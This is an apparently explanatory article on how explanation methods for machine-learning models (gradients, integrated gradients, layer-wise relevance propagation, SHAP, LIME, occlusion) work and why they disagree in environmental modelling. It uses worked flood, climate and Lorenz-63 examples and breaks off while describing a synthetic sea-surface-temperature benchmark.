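# Using several explanation methods together in environmental modelling

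## What do explanation methods compute, and what makes one unfaithful?

Environmental modelling is the prediction of natural processes such as river floods, landslides and changes in climate. Many researchers now use machine learning for this, fitting a flexible mathematical function to past records of rainfall, terrain and river flow instead of solving equations for how water moves through soil. The fitted models can be very accurate, but they may contain thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers which inputs a prediction depends on. An explanation method is a procedure for finding this out from a trained model. Dozens exist, and they often give different results for the same prediction.

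One proposed remedy for unfaithful explanations is to use several methods together. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) compared a dozen methods and variants on neural networks for geoscience and found none that was best in every setting. It recommended that scientists apply many methods and interpret the results as a whole. How much this helps depends on what each method calculates and how that calculation can misdescribe the model.

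### What the modeller wants to know

Suppose a hydrologist has a model that predicts floods accurately in years it was not fitted to, and wants to know which inputs it uses. The hydrologist could want a local or a global explanation. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model forecast a flood on a particular day. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over the whole record. An input can matter globally but not for a given prediction, or the reverse (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). A farmer deciding when to plant may want a local explanation of one forecast (an example from Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*), while a government body setting water policy may want a global one.

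Neither kind of method explains the natural system itself. For example, an upstream river gauge may be the most important input to a flood model, but the gauge does not cause the flood. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) found published applied papers that treat an input's high score as evidence that the input matters in the underlying phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports this inference without strong extra assumptions.

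Even a perfect explanation of an accurate model can be a poor guide to the physics. Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could work out how the true forecast depends on each variable and compare this with explanations of the network. The match was worst in the stable regions of the system, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well while depending on its inputs in the wrong way.

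### The methods

Write f for the model, x for the list of input values on the day in question, and xᵢ for one of them.

The gradient measures sensitivity: how much the prediction changes when one input changes slightly.

sensitivityᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient takes little extra computation for a neural network, since training already requires gradients, but it describes the model's behaviour only very close to x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input alone raised the output above zero. Similarly, if a flood model's predicted probability levels off in extreme rain, the gradient would show rain as irrelevant on the wettest days.

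Input times gradient is a simple way to turn sensitivity into attribution. An attribution scores each input's share of a prediction relative to a baseline (a reference input such as a climatological mean).

attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model with no constant term, input times gradient scores add up exactly to the prediction. The formula implicitly uses a baseline of all inputs at zero, which the modeller does not choose. An input whose value is zero therefore scores zero, regardless of its effect on the prediction. Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sums the cosines of its inputs. When every input is zero, each contributes 1 to the total, but input times gradient assigns 0 to all of them. A temperature of 0 °C would also score zero, though the same temperature in kelvin would not.

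Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the baseline explicit. The modeller picks a baseline b, moves in a straight line from b to x, and averages the gradient along the way. Each input's average is then multiplied by the distance that input has travelled:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Averaging over the path also solves the flat-output problem, because the path includes points where the output is still rising. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

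Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, applies to models with layers, chiefly neural networks. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the prediction and pass it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. At each step a unit k hands its relevance R to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

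R(i←k) = R(k) × z(i,k) / Σ z(h,k)

Here z(i,k) is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all the units feeding k. Suppose k has relevance 3 and its two feeders contributed 4 and −1. The feeders then receive relevance of 4 and −1, which still totals 3. Bach and colleagues define the scheme by the requirement that relevance is conserved between layers, and they acknowledge that many rules satisfy it. A popular variant, the α1β0 rule, counts only positive contributions. In the example, it would give 3 to the first feeder and 0 to the second, so the explanation would no longer show the second feeder's negative contribution.

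Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start with all inputs "absent" and add them one at a time, noting how much the prediction changes when input i arrives. The change depends on which inputs are already there, so the method averages it over every possible order of arrival:

attributionᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

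Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this formula. They proved that, among explanations that add up one score per input, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores plus a starting value sum to the prediction. A missing input gets a score of zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, its score does not fall.

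The theorem takes v as given, but v depends on what it means for an input to be "absent". A flood model cannot run without a value for soil wetness, so "absent" has to mean something like "replaced by values from other days". Lundberg and Lee simplify the calculation by treating inputs as independent, but real weather variables are not independent. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets to evaluate, so most software estimates the Shapley values from a sample. A fast, exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

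LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the model near x with a simpler one. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of x by switching off randomly chosen inputs.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that stay closest to x.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the results and report its coefficients.

If the model curves sharply even close to x, no linear formula will describe it well there. Users can check for this by measuring how well the formula fits. The weighting in step 3 is another weakness. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's original weights are a rule of thumb that does not reproduce Shapley values, and that one specific set of weights does.

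Occlusion is cruder. Replace one input, or one patch of a map, with a reference value and record how far the prediction falls:

attributionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

Permutation importance is a global method. The modeller shuffles one input across the whole record, so that each day gets, for example, the soil wetness of some other day, and measures how much the model's error grows. The method requires observed outcomes as well as predictions, and doesn't explain the prediction for any single day.

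### One prediction worked through

A toy flood model multiplies a rain index r by soil wetness w, so f = r × w. On a day when r = 2 and w = 3, the model predicts 6.

The gradient is w = 3 with respect to rain and r = 2 with respect to wetness, so a small increase in rain raises the prediction more than an equal increase in wetness. Input times gradient gives both inputs a score of 6 (2 × 3 for rain and 3 × 2 for wetness). These scores add up to 12, which is twice the prediction they are supposed to divide between the inputs.

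Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages the gradients along the path (2t, 3t). The average gradient is 1.5 for rain and 1 for wetness, so rain gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and wetness gets 3 × 1 = 3. Shapley values give the same split by averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If rain is added first, it contributes nothing because wetness is still zero, and wetness then contributes all 6. If wetness is added first, rain contributes all 6. The average is 3 for each input.

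If the baseline is instead an ordinary day with r = 1 and w = 1, the model predicts 1 there, which leaves a difference of 5 to explain. Along the straight path, the average gradient is 2 for rain and 1.5 for wetness, and the distances travelled are 1 and 2, so the scores are 2 and 3. The Shapley calculation gives the same scores. Rain adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which averages to 2, and wetness gets the remaining 3.

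| Method | Rain | Soil wetness | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | Rain |
| Input times gradient | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | Soil wetness |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Occlusion, replacing with 1 | 3 | 4 | Soil wetness |

Either input can rank first, depending on the baseline, even when the arithmetic is correct. With a third baseline, a rainless day on equally wet soil (0, 3), rain receives all 6 and wetness receives nothing, because wetness did not change. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar product and conclude that each such answer is valid relative to its own baseline.

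LIME's explanation departs from the model in a different way. Switching the two inputs on and off, with "off" meaning zero, gives four combinations, and the model outputs 6 when both are on and 0 otherwise. A linear fit that weights the four combinations equally assigns 3 to each input, the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted formula predicts 4.5 for the actual day, while the model predicted 6, because a linear formula can't reproduce a product of two inputs.

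The match between integrated gradients and Shapley values is also partly coincidental. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were proposing integrated gradients, consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, as might happen if runoff depended on the scarcer of two conditions. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the smaller input, whereas Shapley values attribute half to each. They call preferring either result somewhat subjective.

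Going from local to global explanations loses information too. On a second day with r = 3 and w = 2, the gradient is (2, 3). Averaged over the two days, the gradients for the two inputs are equal, although they differ on each day. Permutation importance depends on the data as well as the model. In a marsh where w stays close to 3 all year, shuffling wetness would barely change any prediction, so its importance would be near zero, even though the toy model multiplies by wetness every day.

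### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, whether or not that makes physical sense. It is plausible if it matches what experts expect of the physical process.

By this standard, the disagreements in the table don't by themselves show that any method is unfaithful. The gradient (3, 2) faithfully describes how small changes in rain and wetness would affect the prediction, but reporting it as their shares of the prediction would be false. Much apparent unfaithfulness comes from misdescribing a correct number in this way. The rest comes from the methods themselves, which may discard part of the calculation, use too small a sample, or test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in its data.

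An explanation method can discard information, such as the sign of each input's contribution, and still produce a convincing map. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to judge whether circular or square frames covered more of an image, which it did with just over 99% accuracy. They knew in advance that when squares covered more, a correct attribution would give positive scores to pixels in squares and negative scores to pixels in circles. The α1β0 rule of LRP produced a smooth map that picked out every frame and nothing else, but it gave all the frames the same sign, as if circles were also evidence for squares. An analyst who didn't know the correct attribution would have had little reason to distrust this map, yet its correlation with that attribution was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The rule multiplies relevance by positive fractions only, so the inputs' scores all take the sign of the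 output. An LRP variant that mixes two rules reached a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 on the same images.

Guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, is a more extreme case. Sarpong and Commey report experiments in which researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. The method's pictures still looked similar, so they cannot be showing what the network learned.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong, and such an explanation is often the most useful one a modeller can get. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.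 These words have nothing to do with religion, but the explanation correctly described how the program worked, and the program would have failed on messages from other sources.

Higgs and colleagues describe a similar example, a 2026 study in which Tian and colleagues compared the gradients of GraphCast, a neural network for global weather forecasting, with those of a conventional physics-based model. The GraphCast gradients were numerically exact, but they lacked the upstream structure that meteorologists expect and overestimated sensitivity to moisture by a factor of about ten. The fault lay in what the network had learned, and an explanation method that smoothed out these anomalies would have hidden it.

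### The modeller's risk

In both of these cases, someone had independent grounds for saying where the fault was, but a hydrologist with a working flood model usually has none. If the explanation looks odd, the model may be relying on the wrong thing, or the method may be misrepresenting a good model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the model from errors in the method, or either of them from side effects of altering the data. Masking tests, which hide the inputs ranked important and measure how the prediction changes, have the same problem.

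In most studies, the remaining check is expert judgement. According to Mamalakis and colleagues, geoscientists typically assess an explanation by whether it seems physically reasonable, which depends on what the particular scientist already believes. This tests plausibility, and the α1β0 map shows that plausibility does not guarantee faithfulness. The choice of method rarely has a stronger basis. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the gradient's popularity partly to convenience, since any software for training networks already computes it. Someone with a model made of decision trees has a similar reason to use SHAP.

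Higgs and colleagues review a streamflow study in which Tao and colleagues used LRP to compare two neural networks for daily river flow. Tao and colleagues found that precipitation had more relevance in their modified network than in the standard one, and took this as a sign that the modified network had learned more physically meaningful relationships. They may well be right, but a method that exaggerated the role of rain in the modified network would have produced the same result, and it would have seemed plausible because hydrologists expect rain to drive river flow.

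## Why do explanation methods disagree about the same prediction?

Tao and colleagues used only one explanation method in their streamflow study, so no second result could contradict it. A hydrologist who runs another method on the same prediction will often get a different ranking of the inputs. One of the explanations may misdescribe the model, or the methods may have measured different things, in which case both explanations can be faithful. Explanations can also differ between equally accurate models, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats that as a separate problem from disagreement between methods applied to one model.

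### Measuring agreement

Suppose a landslide susceptibility model, which scores each place for how prone it is to landslides, has five inputs. Two attribution methods explain its score for one hillside:

| Input | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Slope | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Elevation | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| River distance | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Land cover | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Method A ranks the inputs by absolute score in the order rain, slope, elevation, river distance, land cover. Method B's order is rain, river distance, elevation, slope, land cover.

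Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked inputs that appear in both lists:

overlap = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

With k = 3, the lists share rain and elevation, so the overlap is 2/3.

Sign agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same sign in both explanations. Elevation lowers the landslide score in one explanation and raises it in the other, so only rain counts, and the sign agreement for the top three inputs is 1/3.

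Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of input i, and n is the number of inputs, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Slope and river distance each move two places, so the squared differences add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Magnitude correlation is the ordinary correlation between the sizes of the scores, again ignoring signs. In the example it is 0.83.

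Two random rankings of five inputs have an average top-3 overlap of 0.6, so the overlap of 2/3 here is barely better than chance. The overlap also changes with k, from 1 for the top input to 1/2 for the top two and back to 1 for the top four. The high correlation between magnitudes comes almost entirely from rain, and without rain it drops to 0.04. One study could report an agreement of 0.83 and another 1/3 for the same pair of explanations.

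### The "disagreement problem"

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and defined the top-k measures above. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists counted different top inputs, a different order or opposite signs as disagreement. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear formula and SHAP reports shares of the prediction, so the researchers' measures use only ranks and signs.

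The team then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. They applied the methods to models trained on four datasets, of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On the news articles, most pairs agreed on both the position and the sign of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

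Sampling error is an unlikely cause. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for the defendant data they calculated the Shapley values from all 128 combinations of inputs. They suggested that the methods produce "differently false explanations" because complex models are harder to explain. They found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

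But the disagreement also had a pattern that this does not explain. On the defendant data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in each pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. This held for every measure and model to which these methods applied. The pairs match what the methods calculate, since the gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, whereas input times gradient and integrated gradients are attributions.

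For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and SHAP ranked a small number of image regions, while the other two methods ranked individual pixels, which may explain the difference more than the methods themselves do.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements and input times gradient in 7%. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with the participant's intuition (32%). A further 23% said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence that a particular explanation is faithful. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work, and 12 of them either used a personal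 rule of thumb or had no way of resolving the conflict. The group is small and may not represent geoscientists, but its members had no better procedure than the one Sarpong and Commey later proposed.

A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), introduced a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement while training a model. This could produce a model whose explanations are more alike, but it would not explain why the methods disagreed about the original model.

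### Different methods answer different questions

To find out whether some of the methods are simply wrong, researchers need a system where they can work out the right answers. The Lorenz-63 system that Higgs and colleagues studied is one. Its state consists of three numbers, which change according to three equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time the state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. Within a lobe, a small disturbance usually makes little difference to the forecast. Near the centre, a small change in x or y can determine which lobe the state enters next.

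The researchers simulated 200,000 steps of this system and trained a neural network with three hidden layers on part of the record. The network takes the current state and predicts the state 25 steps later. They then explained its predictions with seven methods: the gradient, input times gradient, three rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. The baseline for integrated gradients and Shapley values was the system's average state.

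The equations also give the true sensitivity of the later state to each variable in the earlier one. From these true sensitivities, the researchers calculated three reference explanations without using the network at all:

- The sensitivity itself, as a reference for the gradient.
- The sensitivity multiplied by the current value of the variable, as a reference for input times gradient and LRP.
- The sensitivity averaged along a path from the baseline and multiplied by the distance from it, as a reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

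Higgs and colleagues compared all ten explanations at 500 states and found three clusters, each containing one reference and the methods it was meant to match. Each cluster is a method family, a group of methods built on the same mathematical construction. The researchers call the three families sensitivity, implicit-baseline attribution (where the method fixes the baseline) and explicit-baseline attribution (where the user chooses it).

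| Measure | Against the method's own reference | Against another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99, except for one LRP rule | 0.19–0.33 |

Sign agreement here covers all inputs except those with the weakest true effects. It separates the families less clearly than magnitude correlation does, so a study that reported only signs could miss much of the disagreement. The correlation between the signed scores of the sensitivity and implicit-baseline families was between −0.08 and 0.02. A modeller could predict almost nothing about the input times gradient scores from the gradients, even though each score is the gradient multiplied by the input.

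The third Lorenz equation shows how this can happen. The rate of change of z includes the product xy, so its sensitivity to x is y. If x = −5 and y = −6, the sensitivity is −6, and a small increase in x makes z grow more slowly. Multiplying the sensitivity by x gives an attribution of +30, which is how much faster z grows than it would if x were zero. Both results are correct, although their signs differ. Since x and y are each negative about half the time and z is always positive, multiplying by the state should reverse about a third of the signs. The signs would then agree about two thirds of the time, close to what the study found between families.

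The gradient and input times gradient differ most near the centre of the butterfly. The gradient gives x and y their highest scores there, because a small change could send the state into the other lobe. Input times gradient gives them scores near zero, because their values are near zero. Weather forecasters already use sensitivities from physics-based models to decide where extra observations would improve a forecast most, and the gradient serves the same purpose for a neural network. An attribution with the average state as its baseline is more useful for explaining why a forecast differs from the average.

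Methods in the same family can disagree. Input times gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with two of the LRP rules but only 0.68 with the α1β0 rule, which discards negative contributions.

Each method matches its own reference closely partly because of the design. Each reference applies its family's formula to the true sensitivities, so a high score shows that the network learned the sensitivities fairly well, but not that the formula answers the modeller's question. The differences between the references are stronger evidence, because they would remain even with a perfect model and perfect arithmetic. The test system also has only three inputs, so a random guess picks the most important one a third of the time. Researchers rarely have exact equations for real rivers or climates, so they usually can't build such references.

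The earlier finding that explanations matched the physics least where forecasts were best holds for six of the seven methods. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system stretches small disturbances in different directions at each state. Where the stretching was more uneven, forecast errors were somewhat larger (rank correlation 0.23), but the six methods' explanations were closer to their own family's reference (rank correlations between unevenness and explanation error of −0.46 to −0.80). A neural network's gradient is exact, so its mismatch with the physics reflects what the network learned, and the explanation can still be faithful to the network.

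### The choice of baseline

Among methods that let the user choose a baseline, the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, tested this with a neural network and 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The network receives a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and predicts the global average temperature for that year across all 80. To do this well, it has to separate the warming that all the simulations share from natural variation in a single simulation, such as an El Niño. The network's average error was about 0.07 °C.

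The researchers explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for a simulated 2022, with four different baselines. Because the scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, each baseline sets a different total to divide among the regions of the map:

| Baseline | Network output for the baseline | Total to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N |
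| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With a baseline of 0 °C, the explanation shows why the Earth isn't freezing, which is mostly due to the warmth of the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 baseline, it explains global warming, so the Himalayas become very important and many tropical regions no longer stand out. The simulated year used for the 2025 baseline had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, but this pattern barely appears in the explanation, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore this kind of natural variation.

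Each of these maps could be useful, but a researcher who compared one method's map using a 0 °C baseline with another's using an 1850–1880 baseline could easily mistake the difference for a fault in one of the methods. When Mamalakis and colleagues gave integrated gradients and a version of SHAP the same baseline, the maps were almost identical in all four cases. They recommend using the same baseline for every method in a comparison.

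They also warn that the close match may come from their simple network and nearly linear task. According to Higgs and colleagues, integrated gradients and SHAP are guaranteed to agree only when a model's output is the sum of separate effects from each input. If inputs interact strongly, as in a flood model where rain matters more on wet soil, the two methods can differ even with the same baseline.

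Explaining even a simple linear model requires a baseline. If an input has weight w, value x and baseline value b, its attribution is w(x − b). The familiar answer, wx, is the case where b is zero. Input times gradient and some LRP rules also use a baseline of zero. If the modeller first subtracted each input's average, as is common for neural networks, a baseline of zero represents average conditions.

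### Absent inputs and interactions

Methods such as SHAP and permutation importance remove or replace inputs, which adds two more sources of disagreement. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) analyses both.

One reason explanation methods disagree is that they can fill in an absent input differently. A method can use a fixed baseline value, draw values from the whole dataset regardless of the remaining inputs, or draw them only from records where the remaining inputs are similar. If a method removes soil wetness on a day of heavy rain, drawing from the whole dataset may combine the rain with the dry soil of a drought, while drawing from similar records will mostly give wet soil.

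The other reason methods disagree is that they assign credit differently for interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more inputs together. Some methods test an input alone, so it gets no credit for its interactions. Others remove an input from the complete set, so it gets full credit for every interaction it takes part in. Shapley values divide the credit among the inputs involved.

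Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model:

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

All four inputs average zero. The first two are independent, but x₄ tends to be close to x₃, which is always either 1 or −1. Consider a record where x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 2, so that the prediction is 8. If absent inputs take values from the whole dataset, x₁ can receive three different scores:

- Tested alone, it scores 0, because x₂ is as likely to make the product negative as positive.
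- Removed from the complete set, it scores 3.
- As a Shapley value, it scores 1.5, with the other 1.5 going to x₂.

The disagreement about x₃ comes from how the methods fill in the value of x₄, not from an error in any of these calculations. Tested alone, x₃ scores 1 if x₄ takes values from the whole dataset. If x₄ takes only values that fit with x₃ = 1, x₄ averages 1 instead of 0, which adds 2 to the expected prediction and raises the score of x₃ to 3.

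The researchers proved that disagreement caused by interactions between inputs can be separated from disagreement caused by dependence between them. If two methods fill in absent inputs in the same way, any difference between their scores comes from interactions. If they treat interactions in the same way, but one draws values for absent inputs from the whole dataset and the other only from similar records, the difference comes from dependence.

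They used this result to reduce disagreement by dividing the data into regions where interactions or dependence are weak. In hourly bicycle rental data, for example, rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The effect of the hour therefore depended on the type of day, and methods that handle interactions differently disagreed about it. Explaining the two types of day separately removed much of the conflict. After three rounds of splitting, between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the type of model and the methods compared.

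The methods converge partly because the comparison is narrower, with each hour now compared only with other hours in the same region. This can help a modeller who wants to know how rain affects floods on wet soil. But when an effect changes gradually, as the effect of rain might as soil gets wetter, it may take many regions for the methods to agree, which makes the result hard to read.

Filling in hidden data can also change an explanation by adding a misleading signal, as Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) found for flood mapping in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*. They used about 450 satellite radar images to train and test a neural network that labels each pixel as water or background. They then hid one patch of an image at a time and measured how this changed the network's confidence in the pixels it had labelled as water elsewhere in the image. The five ways they tried of filling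 the patch produced different and sometimes contradictory maps of which parts of the image mattered.

Water usually looks dark in radar images. When the researchers filled patches with the darkest value, background areas appeared most important, probably because the dark patch looked like water and disrupted the network's prediction. Shuffling the pixels within a patch made the edges of the water appear most important, because it mixed water and background there. The other three fills (the average background value, a value sampled from nearby pixels, and a patch from another image) gave broadly similar maps.

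The three fills produced similar maps because most of the dataset is background, so each fill usually replaced a patch with something that looked like background. But the maps were not always faithful. Schlegel and Hänsch masked the regions ranked most important and measured how well the predicted water still matched the real water. In two of five groups of images, the match collapsed quickly, as it should if the ranking is right. In the other three groups, the maps from all three fills ranked background above water, and the match declined only slightly until the water itself was masked.

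Patch size mattered too. Larger patches produced higher scores because they removed more of the image, but a large patch over a narrow river also covered its banks, so its single score combined the effects of the river and the banks. Two researchers could both report using occlusion and still get different maps because one used patches 8 pixels wide and the other used patches 128 pixels wide.

### Telling different questions from errors

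Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement before drawing conclusions from it:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, such as pixels, regions or variables.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in absent inputs.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method by running it again with more samples or steps.
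4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the methods match on all these points.

Many reported disagreements would fail the first or second step. The gradient has no baseline and SHAP does, so Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if the two agreed. The photograph results of Krishna and colleagues fail the first step when used to compare LIME with integrated gradients, because LIME scored regions and integrated gradients scored pixels. The climate maps with different baselines fail the second step.

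Suppose SHAP ranks soil wetness first for a flood forecast, while integrated gradients ranks rain first. SHAP may be explaining the probability of a flood, while integrated gradients explains the predicted river level. If both explain the same output, their baselines may differ. Integrated gradients may have started from a day with no rain, while SHAP compared the forecast with a sample of ordinary days. If the rankings still differ with a shared baseline, a hydrologist can run SHAP several times with more samples. If rain and soil wetness swap places between runs, their scores are too close to separate at that sample size.

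However, the protocol has no step for checking how the methods divide interactions. For the model that returns the smaller of two inputs, integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores even when both explain the same output, use the same baseline and are computed exactly. The protocol would classify this disagreement as substantive, although neither method is in error. Sarpong and Commey's more general principle is stricter, since it also requires methods to measure the change from the baseline along the same path. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, while Shapley values add inputs one at a time, so the two can never fully meet that requirement.

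The regional approach of Herbinger and colleagues can fill part of this gap. The hydrologist could explain forecasts for dry and wet soil separately, using a baseline from each group. If the two methods then agree, the original disagreement came from the interaction between rain and soil wetness, and reporting that interaction would be more informative than choosing either ranking. If they still disagree when little interaction remains, the hydrologist has better reason to suspect a software error or a method that discards part of the calculation, as the α1β0 rule does.

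## When is agreement between methods evidence that they are right?

Suppose the hydrologist explains the wet-soil forecasts separately, and SHAP and integrated gradients now both rank rain first. Whether the second result helps confirm the first depends on how often the two methods make the same mistake. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and includes a case study from meteorology, treats agreement among three explanation methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Whether that is justified also depends on how often the methods share mistakes.

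### The argument from independent errors

Suppose a model has ten inputs, and one is the main driver of a prediction. Two explanation methods each identify that driver with probability 0.7. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other nine inputs, so its overall probability of picking a particular wrong input is 0.3/9, or 1/30.

If the two methods err independently, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both name the same wrong input with probability 9 × (1/30)² = 0.01. They therefore agree half the time, and

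P(right | agree) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01) = 0.98

Agreement is strong evidence here because only one of the ten possible answers is right, so methods that err independently rarely give the same wrong answer.

If the second method simply copies the first, they always agree, and the shared answer is right 70% of the time, as it was before the modeller ran the second method. If they act as copies half the time and independently otherwise, then

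P(right | agree) = (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.595 / 0.75 ≈ 0.79

| Relation between the two methods | How often they agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, errors spread evenly | 50% | 98% |
| Independent, but every error falls on the same wrong input | 58% | 84% |
| Copies half the time | 75% | 79% |
| Copies all the time | 100% | 70% |

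Methods can agree on a wrong answer even without copying each other. In the second row, they err independently, but any method that errs selects the same misleading input. That alone raises the chance that they agree on a wrong answer from 2% to 16%.

A modeller can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether methods are copying each other or are independently accurate. Two methods that copy each other half the time agree on 75% of predictions. Two independent methods that are each right about 86% of the time also agree on 75%, but their agreed answers would be right more than 99% of the time.

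The argument also assumes that each method does better than guessing. Two methods that pick one of the ten inputs at random will agree on 10% of predictions, and when they agree, they will be right 10% of the time. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that detects poultry disease from sound, criticises existing agreement measures for not checking whether agreement exceeds chance.

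The figure of 0.7 and the degree of copying are invented. To estimate the real values, researchers need predictions whose correct explanations they already know.

### A benchmark built from sea-surface temperature

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built such a test for climate prediction. It is a synthetic benchmark, an artificial prediction task designed so that the correct attribution is known. They generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea-surface temperature, each divided into 458 grid cells. The values are departures from the seasonal average, and the correlations between cells match those in real observations. (A later benchmark makes the correlations stronger.)

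They then invented a regional climate variable for a network to predict, by adding up one contribution from each cell:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ is a line that changes slope at five points and equals zero when the cell is at its average temperature. Equally large warm and cold departures can therefore have effects of different sizes, as El Niño and La Niña do. Because the contributions add up, the true attribution for cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ), measured against a baseline of average temperatures.

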